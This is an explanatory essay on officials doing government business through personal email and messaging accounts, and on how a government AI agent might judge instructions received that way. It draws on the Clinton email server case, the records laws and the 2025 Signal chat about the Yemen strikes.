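# Official business on personal accounts, and whether government AI should take orders that arrive that way

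## What makes a message official

Senior officials in many countries do part of their public work through private email, messaging apps and personal social-media accounts. An office is a public post whose powers and duties come from law, and it passes from one officeholder to the next. When a message comes from an officeholder's private phone, it can be hard to tell whether they are acting in that office or just talking. Staff have always had to judge this, and some governments are now giving work to AI systems that will have to judge it too.

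Suppose a cabinet secretary texts the head of her department's grants division from her personal phone, "Hold the June payment on the harbor grant until you hear from me." She then sends the same message to an AI agent that schedules the department's payments. (An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as answer questions.) The grants chief and the agent must each decide whether to hold the payment.

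### Four questions for whoever receives it

A message is official only if it passes four tests, which people tend to confuse. Identity is whether the sender is the person named in the message. Authority is whether the sender's office has the power to give the instruction. Capacity is whether the sender is speaking as an officeholder rather than as a private person. Procedure is whether the instruction has gone through the steps that the law or agency rules require before it takes effect.

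A swindler might set up an account with the secretary's name and photograph and use it to order a hold on a payment. A secretary may give that order, it reads as department business, and it needs no paperwork. The only problem is identity, since the secretary didn't write it.

Suppose instead that the secretary writes the order to stop the harbor grant payment herself, means it, and uses the proper form, but the grant belongs to an independent board that Congress created to keep secretaries out of such decisions. She still has no authority to stop the payment.

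Capacity is easier to overlook. The secretary keeps a sailboat in that harbor, and on a Saturday she texts the grants chief, an old friend, that somebody ought to hold the June payment until the contractor stops driving piles at six in the morning. The text is really from her, she has the power to hold the payment, and a hold takes effect on her word alone. But she is complaining as a boat owner, so the grants chief would be mistaken to treat her text as an order and stop the payment on Monday.

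An order can fail because it doesn't follow the required procedure. Suppose she wants to cancel the grant outright, and the department's rules require a signed decision and written notice to the grantee before a cancellation takes effect. If she gives the order without those steps, the grant still stands, even though she has the power to cancel it and meant to do so.

These problems call for different remedies. The obvious safeguard is second-channel confirmation, which means checking an instruction with the sender through a different, official channel before acting on it. A call to the secretary's office line would expose the swindler and would probably resolve the sailboat case too. But the secretary would readily confirm the orders involving the independent board and the missing signature, so catching those problems requires someone who knows the rules.

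### What an official channel does

An official channel is an account, device or procedure that the government provides or approves for its business. A personal channel is an account or device that belongs to the officeholder and that the government does not control. If the secretary had sent her message from her department email, the grants chief would have had decent evidence that she wrote it, because the department issued that account, controls the login and can shut it off the day she leaves. Her choice of that account over her own phone would also have suggested that she meant the message as department business. Aides and lawyers could have seen the message, or at least found it, and one of them might have pointed out that the grant belongs to a board. The mail system would also have kept a copy for her successor to use when the harbor authority sued.

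A government address is evidence that a message is official, but it isn't proof. Aides write from their bosses' accounts, thieves steal passwords, and an order beyond the secretary's power is no more valid when it comes from a government address. A text from a private phone, meanwhile, may be a valid order. If no rule requires such orders to be in writing, the secretary could have told the grants chief in person to hold the payment, and he would have had to hold it. But a text gives him less evidence that it is an order at all, and the department may have no record of it later unless somebody saves it.

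### The federal records rules

Congress has legislated mostly about that trace. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, which contains the records laws, defines a federal record as recorded information of any form that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business and that merits preservation, as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it. Whether something is a record depends on its content and purpose, so it doesn't matter who owns the phone. Spare copies that staff keep for convenience are not records. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, decides doubtful cases, and those decisions bind every agency.

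Each agency head must also document the agency's decisions and essential transactions well enough to protect the rights of the government and of the people the agency's actions directly affect. In the example, the secretary is the agency head, and the harbor authority waiting for its June payment has the kind of interest Congress meant to protect.

Before November 2014, the Federal Records Act did not explicitly limit the use of personal messaging for official business or set a deadline for forwarding those messages (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Congress added both that month. Under 44 U.S.C. § 2911, an officer or employee of an executive agency may not create or send a record from a non-official messaging account unless she copies her own official account at the time or forwards a complete copy to it within 20 days. An intentional violation is grounds for discipline if found by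 the "appropriate supervisor," who for a cabinet secretary can only be the President.

Congress provided for discipline when an official breaks the 20-day rule but attached no consequence to the instruction itself, so whether the secretary forwards her text doesn't determine whether her hold on the harbor payment is valid. If she forwards it on the nineteenth day, she has complied in full, but the grants chief may have stopped the payment on the first day, and the AI agent could have done it in a second. The official copy helps people who review the decision afterwards, but it doesn't help the recipient decide whether to act on the message.

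Section 2911 covers people who create or send a record, but the National Archives' *Federal Records Management* advice to political appointees applies the same routine to work messages they receive on a personal account. Under that advice, if the secretary's text arrives on the grants chief's own phone, he should forward it to his official account.

The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025), a memo to agency records officers, confirmed that federal employees may conduct official business on commercial apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, though individual departments can be stricter, as the Defense Department is. Auto-delete may break the law if users have no way to pick out and save the records first. Staff may discard "transitory" messages, such as those that arrange a meeting, but never one that documents a decision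 or an action by a "Capstone official", a senior official whose messages agencies keep permanently. The secretary's text does both, so it must be kept. The Archives conceded that sorting messages one at a time can be unworkable and pointed agencies to software that captures everything automatically. That software works only on phones and accounts the agency can reach, which usually excludes a secretary's private phone.

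The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request agency records. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency head cannot put work email beyond the statute merely by keeping it on an outside account. The case concerned the private email account of the White House science adviser. The agency still has to find the email, however, and often depends on the official who chose the private account to help find it.

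### The Presidential Records Act in 2026

A different statute covers the President and his staff, and as of 2026 its validity is in dispute. The dispute concerns who owns the papers, so it bears directly on the difference between person and office.

Until the 1970s, presidential papers were treated as the president's own property. When Richard Nixon resigned, he secured an agreement to take his Oval Office tapes and more than 40 million pages of records to California, on terms that allowed for the eventual destruction of the tapes. Congress took the materials back by statute, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) recounts that an appeals court later decided the papers had been Nixon's private property, and that the government paid his estate $18 million for them. For later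 presidents, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 in effect made ownership depend on the capacity in which a record was created. Records that presidents and their staff create in the course of official duties belong to the United States, while purely private material, such as a diary or campaign papers, stays with the President.

In 2014 Congress gave the White House its own version of the 20-day rule, section 2209. It covers the President, the Vice President and their staffs, but under the U.S. Code only the staff face discipline for breaking it.

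On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that the President need not comply with it. The executive branch by custom treats the office's opinions as binding. The office argued that Congress had left presidential papers alone for most of the country's history, which suggested it had no power over them. It also argued that Congress's power over agencies does not extend to the presidency, and that the Act strengthens Congress at the President's expense. It read the 1977 decision as a ruling on one president's materials in extraordinary circumstances, and considered it wrong in any case. The Congressional Research Service found several weak points in the opinion. The office never addressed the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress make rules for federal property, which may be the best basis for the Act. The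 Act also gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. And Congress specified in the Act that if one provision were invalid, the rest should remain in force.

The next day, the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued new guidance. He wrote that staff should still preserve their work, but that they need keep a text message only if it is the sole record of a decision or action, or contains information available nowhere else. Historians and watchdog groups sued and requested an injunction. On May 20, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the Act likely constitutional and the guidance on texts likely in breach of it. The guidance encouraged staff to write up anything unique in an email or memo. They could then delete the text because it was no longer unique, so almost no texts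 would survive. The government showed that it archives texts from work phones but did not show the same for personal phones, even though Warrington had assumed in the guidance that staff would sometimes use them.

According to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*, the order took effect on May 26 and covered most White House staff, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It excluded the President and Vice President because courts generally do not issue orders to a president about his official duties. Judge Bates pointed out that this exclusion matters less than it seems, because when the President sends an aide a message on official business, the aide must keep a record of it, whatever the President does with his own copy. Either way, the public normally cannot get presidential records through FOIA until five years after the term ends.

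The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on October 16, 2026. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) described the administration as claiming that papers created in the White House belong to Donald Trump. It also quoted John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, on the harm in that view, because the next president needs the written documents that are often the only record of what a president told a foreign leader. Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026) reported that the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the President's power over his work papers would end. The court appears not to have ruled by late October.

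This dispute doesn't affect the cabinet secretary's text because she runs an agency. The Federal Records Act governs agencies, and the Justice Department's argument depends on the presidency not being an agency.

### The agent at the other end

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the federal government, launched a platform called USAi in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several companies in one place. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported that by October 2026 GSA was turning it into a paid service. The Pentagon has its own platform, GenAI.mil. To turn a model into an agent, someone has to connect it to a mailbox, a case file or a payment queue and let it make changes there. MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform* describes GSA agreements with two companies,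 CORAS and US AI (no relation to USAi), for products that automate workflows or let agencies build and run autonomous agents, so the harbor-grant agent, though invented, is plausible.

The grants chief can judge the secretary's text using knowledge that this agent lacks. He knows her number, how she writes, and whether she gives orders about money by text. He also knows about the sailboat, and that she was on a plane when the message arrived. If something seems wrong, he can walk down the hall to her office and ask. Hardly any of this is in a manual, and he would struggle to list it if someone asked. The agent has only the words of the message, perhaps a phone number, and whatever its builders wrote down or connected it to. It can't check with the secretary's office unless someone gives it a way to do so and tells it when to use it.

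So the department has to spell out what the grants chief learned over the years. AI developers use the term "principal" for a person or body whose instructions a system is meant to follow, and they have their own rules about who counts as one. The department's rules have to be more specific. They need to settle whether a text from the secretary's private number counts as coming from her, which actions the agent may take in response, and what paperwork a cancellation needs. The agent could easily file the text by logging it as soon as it arrives, but as section 2911 is worded, the secretary would still have to send a copy to her official account.

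The agent's ignorance may be an advantage in one respect. Most of what the grants chief knows is about the secretary as a person, but his duty is to her office. A subordinate who knows his boss well can be quick to give her what she wants, even when she is only complaining about the noise in the harbor.

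## Hillary Clinton's private email server, 2009 to 2013

Hillary Clinton was U.S. Secretary of State from January 2009 to February 2013. Throughout that time she used a personal account for her official email and never used a State Department address. The account ran on a server in the basement of her house in Chappaqua, New York, so the department controlled neither the account nor the machine. Her aides and the department's technicians had to decide how to respond, and they mostly accommodated her.

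The private email system Hillary Clinton used as secretary of state was originally set up for her husband's staff. According to the FBI's *Clinton E-Mail Investigation* (2016), Justin Cooper, an aide to Bill Clinton, bought an Apple server around 2007 to handle the staff's email. In January 2009 Hillary Clinton told aides to create a new account for her, and they put it on that system for convenience. That March, Cooper and Bryan Pagliano, a technician from her 2008 presidential campaign, installed a replacement server built partly from the campaign's old equipment. Pagliano thought he had built it for Bill Clinton's staff. Hillary Clinton told the FBI that she knew nothing about the hardware or its security, and that she went to Cooper when she had trouble with her email.

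Two months later Pagliano joined the State Department's technology bureau as a political appointee. The Clinton family still paid him for technology services, according to *Office of the Secretary* (2016), an evaluation by the department's Office of Inspector General. Hillary Clinton was both his private client and the head of his department. His supervisors said they did not know he was looking after her email during office hours, and they doubted that a full-time government employee could take on a private client in those hours.

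### Five secretaries of state

The inspector general compared Clinton with her three predecessors and her successor.

| Secretary | Department email for official business | Personal email for official business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Madeleine Albright, 1997–2001 | No | No |
| Colin Powell, 2001–2005 | No | Yes; kept no copies |
| Condoleezza Rice, 2005–2009 | No | No |
| Hillary Clinton, 2009–2013 | No | Yes; handed over about 30,000 emails in December 2014 |
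| John Kerry, from 2013 | Yes | Infrequently; said he copied or forwarded it to his department account |

Powell is the only real precedent. When he arrived, the department's email reached only other employees, so he had a private line installed in his office and used a laptop on it to email aides, ambassadors and foreign ministers from a personal account. The department's chief information officer and its under secretary for management both knew. They believed someone had dealt with the security rules, perhaps with a firewall, but other officials at the time were unsure. Powell kept none of the emails, and the inspector general concluded he had broken the department's records policy.

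In an email exchange posted on The Memory Hole 2, a website that archives government documents, Powell warned Clinton that work messages on a BlackBerry could become official records. He wrote that he had got around this by saying little and not using systems that captured the data. His example is a precedent for avoiding the records rules, so it does little to support a claim to have followed them.

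The rules had also tightened since Powell was secretary. From 2005, the department's manual called for normal daily work to be done on systems the department had authorized. The State Department Office of Inspector General found no evidence that Clinton had asked for approval to use her private server instead. The heads of the two responsible bureaus said that she had a duty to discuss it with them and that they would have refused. Clinton and several of her closest aides declined to be interviewed, so this part of the account includes little of her side.

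The State Department treated Scott Gration, the ambassador to Kenya, very differently. In June 2011 its security bureau learned that he had issued a policy letting himself and his embassy use commercial email for daily business. Security officials emailed him, arranged to send a specialist, and sent a cable in July telling him that the department's manual did not allow it. He kept using commercial email. The department began disciplinary proceedings over this and several other infractions, and he resigned before they finished. The inspector general found no other senior official whom the department had tried to discipline for using commercial email for daily business.

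In the same month that Gration's policy came to light, a cable under Clinton's name advised staff at every U.S. embassy and consulate to avoid doing official business from personal email accounts. Clinton was doing so herself at the time. The assistant secretary for diplomatic security had approved the cable, so she may never have seen it.

### The spam filter

In November 2010 the State Department's spam filter was blocking Clinton's emails to employees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Message missing from Clinton's submitted emails, State Dept. confirms* (2016). On November 13 her deputy chief of staff, Huma Abedin, suggested fixing this by either putting her "on state email" or giving out her private address within the department. Clinton was open to a "separate address or device" but did not want "any risk of the personal being accessible." So she would have taken an official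 account if it stayed apart from her private mail, which is roughly what the rules called for, but she never used one. The exchange was missing from the emails she later turned over.

The department adjusted its own defences instead. Federal Times' *Clinton server led to security problems for State IT systems*, a report based on emails the Associated Press had reviewed, described technicians struggling with the problem for weeks in December 2010. Ken LaVolpe, a senior technical official, told them it "should trump all other activities." They turned off software meant to block phishing emails, which trick people into opening something harmful, and another official called the result a "Band-Aid."

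The Associated Press first reported that the technicians had turned off features on Clinton's own server. It corrected this hours later, when the department's spokesman, John Kirby, explained that they had worked on the department's system. The correction makes the episode more serious, because a weaker filter at the department exposed other people's mailboxes as well as hers. Kirby played the matter down, calling it a troubleshooting exercise that involved one of several spam tools and saying that nobody had turned the filters off permanently (Fishel, 2016, *State Department Disabled Security Features Blocking Clinton's Private Email*). Technicians did switch off a security filter to let Clinton's mail through, but only temporarily, and they left other protections running.

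The filter had worked as designed. Mail from an unfamiliar private server looked like spam, and blocking it was a sensible default. The people who changed the filter knew whose server it was, and Abedin was asking them for progress reports. An agency that sets up an AI agent to ignore instructions from outside accounts should expect similar pressure to relax that rule the first time the agent ignores a senior official.

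Late that year, two employees in the technology office that served the Secretary raised concerns about her account with the office's director in separate meetings. One said the account could contain federal records that the department had to preserve. That employee told the State Department Office of Inspector General that the director said department lawyers had approved the system and that the matter was closed. The inspector general found no evidence that the lawyers had approved it. The other employee recalled the director saying that the office's mission was to support the Secretary and that they were never to speak of her personal email again.

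The director, John Bentel, denied that employees ever raised such concerns with him, according to an August letter from the FBI (2016) to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The FBI wrote that it had not pursued the contradiction because it was outside the scope of its investigation. Bentel had declined to speak to the inspector general. Nobody has settled who is right, but two employees described separate meetings, which gives their account some weight. If the second employee remembered correctly, Bentel failed to distinguish between supporting the Secretary's work, which needed records, and supporting her own preference about her phone.

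The department had another chance to move Clinton to an official account in August 2011, when her BlackBerry stopped working. Its executive secretary proposed giving her two devices, one of them with a department account that would hide her identity but be subject to Freedom of Information Act requests. Abedin replied that this "doesn't make a whole lot of sense," and the inspector general found no evidence that Clinton got a department address or device afterwards. The technology office did not refuse to help until October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy knocked out the server in Chappaqua. Its reason was that the server was private.

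The account also made it harder to know who was writing to whom. In January 2011 the technician running the server shut it down twice because he thought somebody was trying to hack it, and Abedin told two colleagues not to email Clinton "anything sensitive." That May, Clinton received a message with a suspicious link from the personal account of one of her under secretaries. She wrote back, "Is this really from you? I was worried about opening it!" She was right to ask, but she sent the question to the same account, where an intruder could have answered yes. Calling the under secretary's office would have given her second-channel confirmation. The FBI never found direct evidence that anyone had broken into Clinton's own account. James Comey, then the FBI's director, still thought a break-in was possible, because hostile actors had got into the private accounts of people she regularly wrote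 to and an intrusion into a system like hers would probably leave little trace (*Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey*, 2016).

### "Send nonsecure"

Of the instructions Clinton sent through the account, one from June 17, 2011, has drawn the most scrutiny. She was waiting for talking points, and her aide Jake Sullivan told her that staff were having trouble with the secure fax. According to The Washington Times (2016), she answered, "If they can't, turn into nonpaper w no identifying heading and send nonsecure."

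When the department released this in January 2016, a senior Republican senator accused Clinton of ordering staff to scrub classified information, according to KSL's *Clinton's request for secure fax Plan B sparks accusations*. The innocent reading depends on the word "nonpaper", which the FBI understood as State Department jargon for a document that staff may hand to a foreign government, with no explicit attribution to the United States and nothing classified in it. Clinton and Sullivan both told agents that they took the message to mean that Sullivan should remove any classified material and send the rest.

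Nobody seems to have carried out Clinton's instruction to Sullivan, which applied only if the fax couldn't be fixed. The fax was fixed, and the FBI found that a secure fax had gone through after her message. It found no sign that anyone had made or sent an unclassified version. Senator Charles Grassley (2016), who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wrote that the department had given him a log showing a secure fax at nine that morning. The department's review concluded that the talking points had never gone to Clinton by email.

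Some doubt remains, because the department could find neither the talking points nor the faxed document. Three months before Grassley wrote, Kerry had told the Senate that the department kept the substance of every such message as well as the log. In this case the department found only a log entry for the fax, and the instruction survived in the personal account.

Without the document, nobody can say whether the instruction would have been lawful if Sullivan had needed to follow it. The talking points concerned a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members, so some of the information in them may have come from other agencies, and the agency that classifies information normally decides when to release it. Removing the heading would not have declassified anything. Comey said that people who know or should know that a subject is classified must protect it even if the page is unmarked.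 Sullivan knew what his department meant by a nonpaper. Somebody new to the job, or an AI agent given only the text of the email, might have deleted the heading and sent the rest.

### The criminal investigation and later reviews

The FBI opened its investigation in July 2015 into whether anyone had mishandled classified information on the server, and Comey announced the results on July 5, 2016. Agents had read all of the roughly 30,000 emails that Clinton gave the department. The agencies responsible for the information decided that 110 of the emails, in 52 chains, contained information that was classified when they were sent or received. Eight of the chains contained Top Secret information, 36 Secret, and eight Confidential, the lowest level. The government classified about 2,000 more emails later.

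The FBI also found several thousand work emails that Clinton had not turned over, three of them classified when sent. In its written report from the same month, the FBI gave a higher count of 81 classified email chains and warned that the number might change because agencies were still sending in their decisions.

Comey called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" but said that no reasonable prosecutor would bring a case. Earlier prosecutions had involved people who deliberately mishandled classified information, exposed vast quantities of it, showed disloyalty or obstructed justice. But one of the relevant laws makes gross negligence a crime without requiring proof of intent. The FBI told the Senate that the Justice Department had charged only one person under that provision in 99 years, in a case with signs of espionage, and had dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to another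 offense.

The prosecutors' reasons had a lot to do with how people in a department ordinarily write to their boss. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018), the emails lacked proper classification markings, and their senders were writing to other officials in the course of their work, often trying to "talk around" the classified parts. Clinton relied on her staff to handle classified material properly, and PBS reported that she told the FBI she saw no reason to second-guess those on the "front lines." Her staff wrote to her at the only address she used. This helps explain why the prosecutors could not show intent, and it may also explain how classified material reached the account.

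The inspector general found that five FBI employees on the case had exchanged political messages on FBI devices, some of them hostile to Donald Trump, but he found no evidence that political bias had directly affected the investigative decisions he examined. He was much more critical of Comey, who had hidden his plan for a press conference from the Attorney General, Loretta Lynch, so that she could not stop him. The inspector general called this insubordinate and found that Comey had usurped her authority. Comey spoke as FBI director at an official briefing, but he lacked the authority to make the announcement because the decision on charges belonged to the Justice Department. The day after the announcement, Lynch accepted the prosecutors' recommendation to close the case.

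The State Department's security bureau separately reviewed whether individual employees had broken the department's security rules. When it finished in September 2019, it held 38 people responsible for 91 violations and could not establish who was to blame for another 497. It found no persuasive evidence of systemic, deliberate mishandling of classified information. These were administrative findings, and such a violation can affect a person's security clearance without being a crime.

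These inquiries dealt with records, classified information and security. None treated an instruction as invalid because Clinton had sent it from her own account, and the people who received her emails had acted on them as they would have on any other message from the Secretary.

### Clinton's defence

Clinton said she had used one account for convenience, so that she could carry a single device. Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI had found she used many devices. This weakens her explanation, though someone who often replaces their phone could use several in four years while carrying only one at a time. The department's poor equipment is better evidence in her favor. In June 2011 a former director of policy planning wrote to her that it was so antiquated that "NO ONE uses a State-issued laptop" and that even high officials routinely resorted to home email. The State Department Office of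 Inspector General identified more than 90 employees who had sometimes used personal accounts for work under Powell and Rice, but it found that only three officials, Powell, Clinton and Gration, had relied entirely on outside systems.

Her most interesting argument was about copies. Her representative told the department that Clinton's practice was to write to officials at their government addresses, so the department already had her emails to the extent that it kept theirs. As a matter of law this was wrong. Federal rules did not count a copy in somebody else's mailbox as preservation, and Clinton should have printed and filed the records in her own office. (The 20-day rule came only after she had left.)

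Factually, she was partly right. The Defense Department still had 19 emails between her and General David Petraeus that were missing from what she turned over, and the FBI recovered others from the government accounts of people she had written to. But four of her closest aides also used personal accounts for work, and some of their work email never passed through a government system. Messages that people outside government sent to her private address left no copy in a government account. When the spam filter blocked a message, the recipient's mailbox would not have held a copy either.

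Even where copies existed, the department had trouble finding them. Its archived mail files had no reliable inventory, and some had passwords that nobody remembered. Finding an email that staff had printed since 1997 would have meant searching almost 3,000 boxes by hand.

The National Archives thought that Clinton's handover of 55,000 printed pages in 2014 partly made up for the failure. Her own lawyers had sorted more than 60,000 messages into official and personal email. Comey said that they had relied on header information and search terms instead of reading each message, had almost certainly missed some work emails, and had then deleted everything they did not return. He found no intentional misconduct in the sorting. If she had used a department account, the department would have had all the messages, and its own staff could have sorted them.

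### The science adviser's account

On the day of Comey's announcement, a federal appeals court ruled in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016) that FOIA applies to an agency head's outside email account. The institute, a free-market think tank, had asked for the work emails that John Holdren, the science adviser and head of the office, kept on an account at the Woods Hole Research Center, his former employer. The office had refused to search the account, arguing that a private organization controlled it, and a district judge had dismissed the case.

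The appeals court reversed that decision. Judge David Sentelle reasoned that an agency can act only through its officials, so when its head holds work records, the agency holds them too. Otherwise, he wrote, a department head could leave paper files at his daughter's house and claim they were under her control.

The government had relied on a 1980 Supreme Court case about Henry Kissinger, who as Secretary of State had given transcripts of his telephone calls to the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court held that the State Department was not withholding the transcripts because it no longer had them. Sentelle thought Holdren's case was different because the Library had claimed a right to hold Kissinger's transcripts, while Holdren was still running the agency whose emails he held. The appeals court sent the case back without ordering the release of any emails. Its ruling applied only to Holdren's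 work messages, so his personal messages in the same account stayed private.

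## The Signal group chat on the Yemen strikes, March 2025

Less than nine years after the FBI closed its case on Clinton's server, much of the national security cabinet used Signal to discuss a coming military attack. Signal is a free commercial app that encrypts messages and lets users set them to delete themselves. On March 15, 2025, U.S. forces struck the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of northern Yemen. Michael Waltz, the President's national security adviser, set up a Signal group called "Houthi PC small group" to coordinate the days around the attack. ("PC" stands for principals committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise on national security.) The group's 19 members included Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of the CIA. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, was also a member.

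Waltz had added Goldberg by mistake, and nobody in the published messages asks who he is. People on Signal usually appear under a name they choose, which makes the app useful to impostors. In the days after the story broke, at least three members changed their display names, including John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, who changed his to "John". Signal's encryption protects messages from people outside the group, so it didn't stop Goldberg from reading them.

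Most of what is known about Hegseth's part comes from a report by the Defense Department's internal watchdog (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). The chairman and the senior opposition member of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for an inquiry. The office released the report to the public on December 4, 2025 (McBrien, 2025).

### Two hours before the first strike

At 8:54 p.m. Eastern time on March 14, General Michael Kurilla, the head of U.S. Central Command, used the department's network for secret information to email the attack plan to Hegseth's office and the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The email, marked SECRET and not to be shared with foreigners, gave the aircraft, weapons, launch times and strike times.

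Hegseth spent the next day at his home on Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington, where the department had set up a temporary secure room. A junior military assistant and a "personal communicator" were with him. The communicator was one of a team of government technicians who go everywhere with the Secretary so that he can immediately reach other senior officials by voice or text, classified or unclassified. He read Kurilla's email there and talked to Central Command over secure lines. At 11:44 a.m. he used his personal phone to post the timetable in the Signal group.

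His message listed when the F-18s would take off, when the drones would reach their target and when the first Tomahawk missiles would launch. It also contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning that operational security was intact. Kurilla had written the same words in his email, where they were more accurate than in the Signal chat.

| Eastern time | Official channels | Signal group |
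| --- | --- | --- |
| March 14, 8:54 p.m. | Kurilla emails the plan, marked SECRET | |
| March 15, 11:35 a.m. | Hegseth speaks to Kurilla | |
| 11:44 a.m. | | Hegseth posts launch and strike times |
| 12:55 p.m. | Kurilla emails revised times | Nobody posts the revised times |
| About 1:45 p.m. | The first strikes begin | |
| 1:48 p.m. | | Waltz reports that a building has collapsed |
| 5:20 p.m. | | Hegseth writes that strikes will go on for hours |
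| 9:11 p.m. | Kurilla emails a summary of the day | |

By 12:55 p.m. the times in the chat were slightly out of date. The mismatch helped the inspector general establish that Hegseth had worked from the previous evening's email. It did no harm, because nobody in the group was carrying out the strikes. But an official who had planned a call to an ally around Hegseth's times would have had the wrong ones, and the corrections were on a network the Signal group wasn't part of.

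### Who was giving the orders

Before the strikes, the group mostly argued about whether to delay them. On March 14 Vance wrote that he thought they were making a mistake and that there was a strong case for waiting a month, though he would support the others if they disagreed. Hegseth replied that a delay would not change much and that he would go ahead if the final vote were his. He later reminded the group that the President still had 24 hours to decide.

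A member shown as "S M" then wrote, "As I heard it, the president was clear: green light". This was almost certainly Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, because the Defense Department's copy of the chat shows Waltz adding Miller by name where The Atlantic's copy shows him adding "S M". The published transcript shows no more debate about timing after that. Miller had no power to order a strike and was only relaying what he remembered the President saying, but that seems to have been enough to end an argument among cabinet members.

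No aircraft launched on orders given in the Signal group. By law, the chain of command in such an operation runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the regional commander. That was Kurilla, who does not appear among the people posting in the group. The written assignments that followed from the President's guidance went out on the classified network, and Waltz told members to look for them in their "high side inboxes". Hegseth spoke to Kurilla nine minutes before he told the group that he had just confirmed the launch with Central Command. By then he was telling colleagues about a military decision that none of them had to help carry out.

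The chat did carry some small instructions. Waltz asked each member to name someone on their staff as a contact for the next few days, and they did, including Hegseth. A text message is good enough for that. But the request for contacts, the remembered "green light" and the bombing timetable all arrived in the same thread and looked much alike. The people reading it knew that planes would fly only on orders sent some other way, but someone would have to tell an AI agent that.

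### Authority over the content, but not over the channel

Hegseth's main defence was that he had the authority to decide what was secret. In a written statement of July 25, 2025, he described himself as the department's original classification authority, an official who can classify or declassify information. He wrote that he had typed an unclassified summary into the chat, using "non-specific general details" from the briefing that either were not classified or could be safely declassified by him.

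The DoD Office of Inspector General agreed that he had this power. Under the executive order on classified information, the Secretary can overrule anyone else in the department who classifies its information, including Kurilla, and only the President can overrule the Secretary.

The inspector general nonetheless found that Hegseth had broken DoD Instruction 8170.01, the department's rule on electronic messaging. The rule bars staff from putting "nonpublic" information on a messaging service the department does not control, however secure the service seems. Information is nonpublic until somebody clears it for release, and nobody had cleared the launch times of the upcoming attack. Even if Hegseth had properly declassified his whole message, the rule would still have barred him from sending it by Signal from his own phone.

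There is an exception, and it has three conditions that must all be met:

- there is an emergency or some other critical mission need;
- official means of communication are unavailable, impractical or unreliable;
- the use is in the interest of the department's missions or the government's.

Convenience and personal preference don't justify using a personal account for official business. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion report issued the same day, recounts an example of justified use that Patrick Shanahan gave as deputy secretary in 2018. An official is out of the office, can't access official systems, and needs to send an urgent email about a mission.

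Hegseth, by contrast, could plausibly have claimed a critical mission need and a government interest, but he had secure equipment in the room and a technician to work it. The inspector general found that he could have used that equipment to give the same officials what they needed. It would be hard for him to argue that a group text was the only practical way to reach so many people on a Saturday, because he wrote in his statement that he understood the White House and other principals had already received a similar detailed briefing through official channels.

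The instruction also allows the heads of the department's main branches to approve official use of outside apps, but it doesn't explain how they should do so. A 2023 memo supplied a procedure that ended with the department's chief information security officer. The department left that procedure out when it revised the instruction on March 12, 2025, three days before the strikes. Its acting chief information officer later admitted there was confusion over who could grant a waiver. The confusion doesn't help Hegseth much, since he did not claim to have a waiver.

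As head of the department, he could presumably have had the instruction changed, but only by issuing a new one. Until he did, the old one applied to him too.

It is also doubtful that Hegseth declassified anything. Under the department's manual, officials mark information as declassified before they treat it as unclassified, so that readers can see who authorized the change. Hegseth's message had no such marking. In mid-April a Central Command official told investigators that, to the official's knowledge, nobody had asked to declassify the plan and it was still SECRET. Hegseth did not describe his decision until July. The inspector general did not pursue the question and generously wrote that Hegseth had "determined" the information did not require classification, relying on his word about a decision he had declined to discuss in an interview.

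Hegseth also argued that the message could not have hurt anyone. He wrote that it named no targets or locations and described only "overt actions" that any observer in the area could see. But he posted the times half an hour before the first planned launch, before there was anything to see. The inspector general concluded that if the Houthis had obtained the message, they might have moved their people and equipment or prepared to counter the attack, and American pilots could have been harmed. None of that happened during the operation, and The Atlantic published nothing until March 24.

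Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration". Defense One (2025) rejected that description, quoting the finding that Hegseth had not complied with the instruction. The report's only recommendation did not concern Hegseth, which may have encouraged the spokesman. The inspector general recommended that Central Command check how it marked classified documents, because Kurilla's emails carried the SECRET marking at the top and bottom but not on each paragraph. He made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal, which he considered one instance of a department-wide problem.

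### What investigators could not see

Hegseth declined to be interviewed and would not give investigators access to his phone. His office supplied screenshots from March 27, but the strike message had disappeared by then. The group's messages were originally set to delete after a week. On March 16 Waltz lengthened the timer to four weeks, but the change didn't apply to messages already sent. The screenshots also show that after The Atlantic's first article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account shortened the timer to eight hours.

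The inspector general therefore had to rely on The Atlantic's transcript, which came from the one member of the chat who should not have been in it. This was the most complete record of the cabinet-level discussion available to him. The White House counsel's office had compiled a fuller version from participants' phones and published reports, and the department had filed it in an official records system. When the inspector general asked for a copy, the department refused, saying it had not created the record. He had no jurisdiction over the White House, so he could not investigate Waltz's conduct. He also did not try to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

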